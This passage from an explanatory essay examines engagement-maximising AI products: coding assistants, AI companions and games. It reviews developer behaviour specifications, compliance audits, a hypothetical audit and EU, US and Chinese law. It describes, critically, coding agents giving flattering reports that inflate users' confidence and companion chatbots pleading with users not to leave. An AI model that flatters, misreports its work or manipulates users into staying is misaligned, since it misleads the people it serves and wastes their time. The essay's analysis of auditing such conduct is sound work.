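Seventy-eight percent of participants said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more, so giving people more to decide doesn't have to make a product less pleasant. The trained assistant also made shorter suggestions, though, and people might have liked any assistant that interrupted them less. But in simulations with an AI playing the programmer, trained assistants beat untrained ones limited to short suggestions, which is some evidence that where a suggestion stops matters as well as how short it is.

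Ellis and colleagues didn't test what people could do afterwards without the assistant. Writing predictable code may also be useful practice, since a beginner may need to write the same loop 20 times before it becomes obvious. The method also assumes that the user can take over when the assistant stops. The man with the running club can't write the next token, so an agent for him would have to stop at decisions he understands, such as who can see the members' phone numbers.

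The training also inherits the flaw in empowerment described at the start, so an assistant could leave its user hundreds of decisions about colours while making the important ones itself.

### What developers promise

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version aimed for models that "empower developers and users". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says the document also commits it to optimising replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" allows longer use that helps people, but it also lets OpenAI decide which use counts as helpful.

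OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the aim of the agency value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new guidance on agency is a default. Developers and users can change most defaults, so a company that builds an AI companion on an OpenAI model may be able to weaken this one.

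The new document also addresses what people would want on reflection. A passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* describes a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help her reconsider, but it shouldn't act as if she has already made the decision it expects her to make. By the same reasoning, a coding agent could mention to the man with the running club that he has work at nine, then build the reminders if he still wants them.

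Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is whether to interrupt someone who is enjoying himself at two in the morning. He may regret the night if the agent never mentions the time, but reminding him every ten minutes would be treating him like a child.

Anthropic publishes a similar document, which it calls a constitution and uses in training its Claude models. The January 2026 version accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

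### Do the models keep the promises?

OpenAI tested how often its models comply with its Model Spec, using scenarios that cover as much of the document as possible. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. OpenAI released these tests in March 2026, so the scores don't cover the guidance on agency that it added in October. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI still says its models don't fully reflect the document.

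An overall score can also hide a serious fault. A model could follow 95% of the rules and still flatter people whenever they seemed lonely. No test of replies can check the promise about time spent, which concerns what the company optimises for. A warm reply looks the same whether the company trained the model to comfort people or to bring them back. To check, an outsider would need to see the company's training rewards and the results of its A/B tests.

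*SpecEval* (2025) describes an audit independent of the developer's own testing. One model writes prompts testing each statement in a developer's published rules, the developer's model answers them, and a judge model checks whether the answers comply. In the main results, the judge is also the developer's own model, so the developer can't easily blame violations on a rival's misreading of its rules. But a model may score answers like its own too generously. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should describe how they make models follow their rules and report how well they succeed.

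### Auditing an imaginary coding agent

The maker of a hypothetical coding agent for beginners charges for each request. After every task, the agent reports that the work is finished and praises the user's idea. An auditor suspects that these reports make people feel more skilled than they are and keep them working longer than they want.

The auditor randomly divides 3,000 new customers into three equal groups for eight weeks. One group gets the agent as sold. The comparison group gets a version with the same model, speed and suggestions for what to build next, but the agent's reports list which independent tests passed and failed and contain no praise. The third group gets access only after the eight weeks, to show how people do without the agent.

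Logs record how long people use the agent. The auditor randomly samples 1,000 hours of use from each of the first two groups. A week after each hour, the auditor asks the user whether they were glad they had spent it using the agent. At the end, everyone receives a small program with ten bugs, predicts how many they can fix without AI, and then tries. The auditor also shows people three finished versions of a project and asks which one follows the plan they chose.

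| Invented results | Agent as sold | Honest reports | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use a week | 9 | 7 | – |
| Hours that users were glad of | 62% | 74% | – |
| Faults people expected to fix | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Faults they fixed | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| People who recognised their own plan | 35% | 35% | – |

These results would show a problem. People who used the agent as sold overestimated themselves by three faults, compared with 0.8 for those who got honest reports and 0.5 for those on the waiting list. They could repair no more than people who had never used it. They also used the agent for nine hours a week, two more than the honest-report group. They weren't glad of about 3.4 of those hours (38%), compared with 1.8 hours in the honest-report group. So the cheerful reports added about 1.6 hours a week that people weren't glad of and only 0.4 that they were. The 12-point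 gap in the share of hours people were glad of has a margin of error of about four points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The maker earns money from those extra hours. The auditor would need the company's records to complete the case for exploitation. Those records might show that the company once tested plainer reports and dropped them because people made fewer requests.

The choice of plans is a separate fault. People recognised their own plan barely more often than the 33% they would get by guessing, so choosing a plan made almost no difference to what the agent built. But both groups had the same choice, so this audit can't show whether having a choice kept anyone working longer.

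Other results would call for different responses. If people became overconfident but didn't work extra hours they didn't want, the company should correct its reports but wouldn't need to limit anyone's use. If people worked unwanted hours without becoming overconfident, they might be enjoying the praise, and better stopping points might help more than better information. If people with honest reports worked longer because they could see what was broken, were glad they had spent the time and fixed more faults at the end, the longer hours would be a good sign.

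## What do existing and proposed laws cover?

Lawmakers have written rules about manipulation, addictive features, companion chatbots and spending in games, but these rules don't mention a desire for mastery. Many of the strictest protect only minors, and consumer law generally doesn't cover people who use a product for work. So if an auditor showed that a coding agent inflated its users' confidence and kept them working too long, it might be hard to name a law the maker had broken.

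### Manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright. It has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To use its ban on manipulation, a regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system uses a technique that works below people's awareness, or one that is purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
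2. The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission said in its February 2025 guidelines that a system can meet the "purposefully" test even if no person intended the manipulation. The word may therefore not excuse a company whose chatbot learned to manipulate users in training. The guidelines aren't binding, but they matter for products tuned by experiment, where nobody may have planned the result.

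Harm is the hardest of the four to prove. An AI companion that delays a goodbye by 80 seconds has changed someone's decision, but 80 seconds is not a significant harm. A regulator would have to show what many such delays did to a person over months. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover it because it isn't likely to harm them significantly.

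Article 5 separately bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Here too, the regulator must show distorted behaviour and significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is a game that studies each child's behaviour and gives personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The Commission doesn't count loneliness as a specific social situation, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

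### Addictive design in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't done this. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations as addictive features. The Commission believes that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It based this view partly on the company's internal data and documents, which outside researchers rarely see. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

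The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook in July. NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 6% of worldwide revenue, or about $12 billion for their owner, Meta. In November, the Commission added a second preliminary finding against TikTok, over a feed that shows people more and more of whatever they have reacted to, including videos about sadness or body image (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

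This law does much less about AI companions. It mainly covers services that spread users' posts to the public, and its duties on systemic risk apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users worldwide, so it would have been well below that threshold even if all of them had lived in the EU.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would cover any business with an online interface for consumers. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). Fernandes and Palumbo point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026) that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on minors, are the first EU legislative texts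 to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, if the company intended that effect or could reasonably have foreseen it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*). Article 17 mentions autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. The Act would also ban manipulative interfaces in general and blacklist ten tricks. One of these is repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*).

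Consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", usually decisions about buying. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposed act would confirm that continuing to use a service is also such a decision. A regulator could then act against tricks that waste people's time without taking their money. The Commission estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of lost time.

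The proposal would also change who counts as vulnerable. Besides age and disability, authorities could consider a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that circumstances can make people vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that tiredness, distress and loneliness can all change how people respond to commercial pressure, and that companies can detect these states. The proposed definition might cover a woman who talks to an AI companion every night after a divorce, but probably not someone who is merely tired.

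### Addictive design in American courts

In the United States, most of the pressure has come from lawsuits. Section 230, a federal law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, so people who say social media harmed them sue over the design of the service instead. To win a claim for a defective product, they have to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous and caused their injury. They can also sue the company for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care.

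In 2026, a Los Angeles jury in a negligence case found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The verdict was for $6 million (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). The trial judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

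Six million dollars is trivial to either company, but many other people have brought similar claims. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, though it gives plaintiffs a reason to pursue their claims and companies a reason to settle. Chatbot makers may be more exposed than social media companies because Section 230 was meant to shield companies from liability for other people's words, and a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system.

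### Companions

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

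An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill, so California now regulates what operators disclose and how they handle emergencies, but does little to limit engagement optimisation.

New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human when a conversation starts and every three hours if it continues. The reminders are required for adults as well as minors, but they don't have to suggest a break. Operators must also have a procedure for users who may harm themselves.

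As introduced in the Senate in October 2025, the federal GUARD Act would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check every user's age. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry a month earlier, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they make money from engagement, design characters and measure harm. Such an inquiry can reveal a company's methods, but it isn't an accusation and carries no penalty.

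China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. Under the draft, providers may not design services to addict users or replace human contact. They must assess how dependent a user has become, intervene if the dependence looks extreme, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Emotional companion services must also be easy to exit and must stop when the user asks to leave.

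To judge whether someone is dependent, a provider would have to analyse their moods, habits and private conversations, and it could use the same analysis to work out who was most likely to stay. American rules that require reminders protect people less, but they don't require a company to know how lonely its users are.

### Games

Laws on games mostly concern spending. Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes broke the country's gambling law, but enforcement has been weak. In 2022, the researcher Leon Xiao found loot boxes in 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium. The Netherlands' highest administrative court cancelled a €10 million fine against Electronic Arts the same year, because it didn't consider the company's loot boxes a separate game of chance. Brazil has since banned loot boxes in games that children are likely to play.

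American regulators have used general consumer law. In 2022, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million to settle the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) claim that confusing buttons in Fortnite had led players to buy things by accident. In 2025, the company behind Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent. The FTC had accused the company of misleading players about the odds and the real cost of prizes.

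The Digital Fairness Act would ban paid loot boxes and features that let players pay to win or to progress for everyone under 18. Adults could still buy loot boxes, but games would have to disclose the odds and let every player switch the boxes off. Games would also have to show prices in real money alongside prices in their own currency.

China directly limits how long minors can play online games. In 2019, it restricted them to 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. Since 2021, it has allowed them to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

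David Zendle and colleagues tested the 2019 limits in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (2023), using logs covering about 7 billion hours of play. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week. It didn't become less common after the limits came in. An account was 1.14 times as likely as before to show heavy play in a given week, but the researchers had decided in advance to disregard any change smaller than a doubling.

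The logs didn't record players' ages, so the far larger number of adults could have hidden a drop in play among minors. Minors may also have played on a parent's account. The study covers the milder 2019 limits, and the hour-long windows of 2021 may have worked better. Still, its results are a reason not to assume that a strict rule changes what people do.

### The end of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, was already struggling when families began to sue it. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She said he had become attached to one of the app's characters. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. Later that year, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle the Florida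 case and several others.

States, including Kentucky, continued to bring their own claims, and the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Futurism reports that investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the collapse. Running chatbots for millions of users who mostly pay nothing is expensive, and the company had already limited free users' swipes to save money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from a small blog, links to an earlier report that the company had cited both high costs and potential litigation.

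A company in bankruptcy has to raise what it can for its creditors, and Character.AI offered its models, training data and users' private conversations for sale or license (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The conversations included chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts. The opening deal was worth $10 million and put no privacy limits on the buyer, a company formed the day before it bid (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

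The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI selling user data. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) quotes one of them complaining of a sale "without instituting meaningful safeguards". The attorneys general said the company had promised users it would never sell their data, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). In a test by consumer groups, one of the company's chatbots, posing as a therapist, had told the tester that anything shared "stays just between you and me".

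A different offer won the auction in early December, at just over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI announced that the service would keep running and that users' data would go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. So the attorneys general seem to have gained a lot for minors, but the buyer would still receive what adults had confided to characters over the years.

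The price was about 3% of the company's former value, or roughly $1.60 for each monthly user. Liability is supposed to make companies pay for the harm they do, but it works badly when a company has little money left. Bankruptcy also generally halts private lawsuits and leaves the people suing to share the remaining assets with other creditors. Here those assets included users' secrets, so the need to compensate some users became a reason to sell what others had said in private. A failing company also has much less reason to keep its promises than one that expects to survive and has a reputation to protect.

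### Three products

The gaps are easier to see with three products: an AI companion that pleads when its user says goodbye, a game that picks opponents so that players about to quit get a win, and a coding agent that a software engineer uses for her job and can't put down at night.

| | Pleading companion | Game that arranges wins | Coding agent at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Only with proof of significant harm | Same, but easier for children | Same as the companion |
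| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Probably covers repeated pleas | Possibly an off switch | No, because it protects consumers |
| California and New York companion laws | Reminders, but no rule against pleading | Generally no | No |
| China | Draft rules forbid obstructing an exit | Time limits for minors | Neither set of rules |

AI companions that plead with users to stay are the best covered, at least on paper, and China's draft deals with them most directly. Europe's ban on repeatedly trying to reverse a user's decision would fit a character that pleads three times, though a court might have to decide whether a chatbot's reply is part of an "interface". The ban would be harder to apply to a single promise of one more thing to say, which was the reply that kept people longest. In California, an adult's companion can plead without limit, provided that the operator meets its duties on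 disclosure and suicide prevention.

Loot box rules don't cover a game that arranges wins through its choice of opponents, because nobody is paying for a random prize. The maker might have to let players turn this feature off if it could foresee that arranged wins would encourage compulsive play. But players can't see who chose their opponents or why, so they may not know the feature exists. If the maker advertised fair matches, regulators in Europe or America could treat the arrangement as deceptive under ordinary consumer law. Otherwise, adults have little protection. In China, children would have to stop playing at 9 p.m. whether or not the wins were arranged.

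The coding agent falls outside nearly all of these laws. EU consumer law protects people acting outside their trade or profession, so it would cover the man with the running club but not an engineer using the same agent for her employer. The AI companion laws in California and New York exclude tools for productivity and technical help. Article 5 of the AI Act protects workers, but only against manipulation that causes significant harm, and offering a useful next step probably isn't manipulation.

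Labour law covers some of the gap. The EU requires employers to give workers 11 hours of rest in every 24, and an employer might violate this rule by setting quotas that people can meet only by working at night. But the rule is designed for pressure that comes from the employer, so it fits badly when an engineer works late without being told to, as Eren Celebi said he did. In the United States, salaried software engineers usually have no right to overtime pay, so a company may not notice the extra hours.

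### Objections

European law already forbids much deceptive design. EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies called the existing rules sufficient when the Commission asked for comments on its plans. They are partly right, but regulators have had to prove unfairness case by case, and deceptive design has spread anyway. A blacklist of deceptive designs would make the easy cases quick. It would not help the engineer, because consumer law doesn't apply to her.

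In the United States, the main constitutional objection to such laws is that they restrict free speech. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that video games are protected speech and struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors. A law against a companion chatbot saying "please don't go" would regulate particular words, so a company could challenge it on similar grounds. The judge in the Florida case declined to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech, but other courts may disagree. Rules about buttons, time limits and notifications are probably safer, because they don't restrict what the chatbot can say. In 2025, a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law restricting addictive feeds for minors.

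Another objection is that adults should decide for themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features for everyone by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt businesses and consumers' experience. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that the Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen said many consumers want these features and that "For adults, we want choice and transparency". The think tank CERRE also warns, in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), that careless rules could destroy what is good about potentially addictive features.

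Critics in the European Parliament reply that an off switch hidden in the settings leaves it to users to turn off a feature designed to overcome their self-control. They want such features off until a user asks for them, as did 58% of the people who supported EU action in the Commission's consultation. The critics have the better argument, because adults can still choose, and someone who likes autoplay can turn it on in a few seconds. An opt-out is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's complaint that TikTok's time-management tools fail because users can easily dismiss them. The case for having features off by default is weaker for a coding agent, where the feature that keeps people up may be the one that makes it useful.

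Causation is harder to deal with. A jury only has to decide whether a design contributed to one person's injury, and it can hear years of detail about that person's life. A regulator who restricts a feature for everyone needs evidence about users in general, and nobody has yet established how common compulsive chatbot use is or which features cause it. The makers could produce much of this evidence by asking users about regret in the A/B tests they already run. The Digital Fairness Act would lower the burden somewhat by requiring an off switch for any feature whose maker could reasonably foresee compulsive use.

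Laws on companions most often rely on reminders, but there is little evidence that reminders work. The phone app that reduced use made people wait and offered them a way to turn back, which a notice doesn't do. Telling people they are talking to an AI may not help much either. In the experiment on quarrels described earlier, people who knew that flattering advice came from an AI were swayed just as much by it. The three-hour interval is also long enough that a teenager in California could talk to a companion for two hours and fifty minutes every night without the law ever requiring a reminder to take a break.
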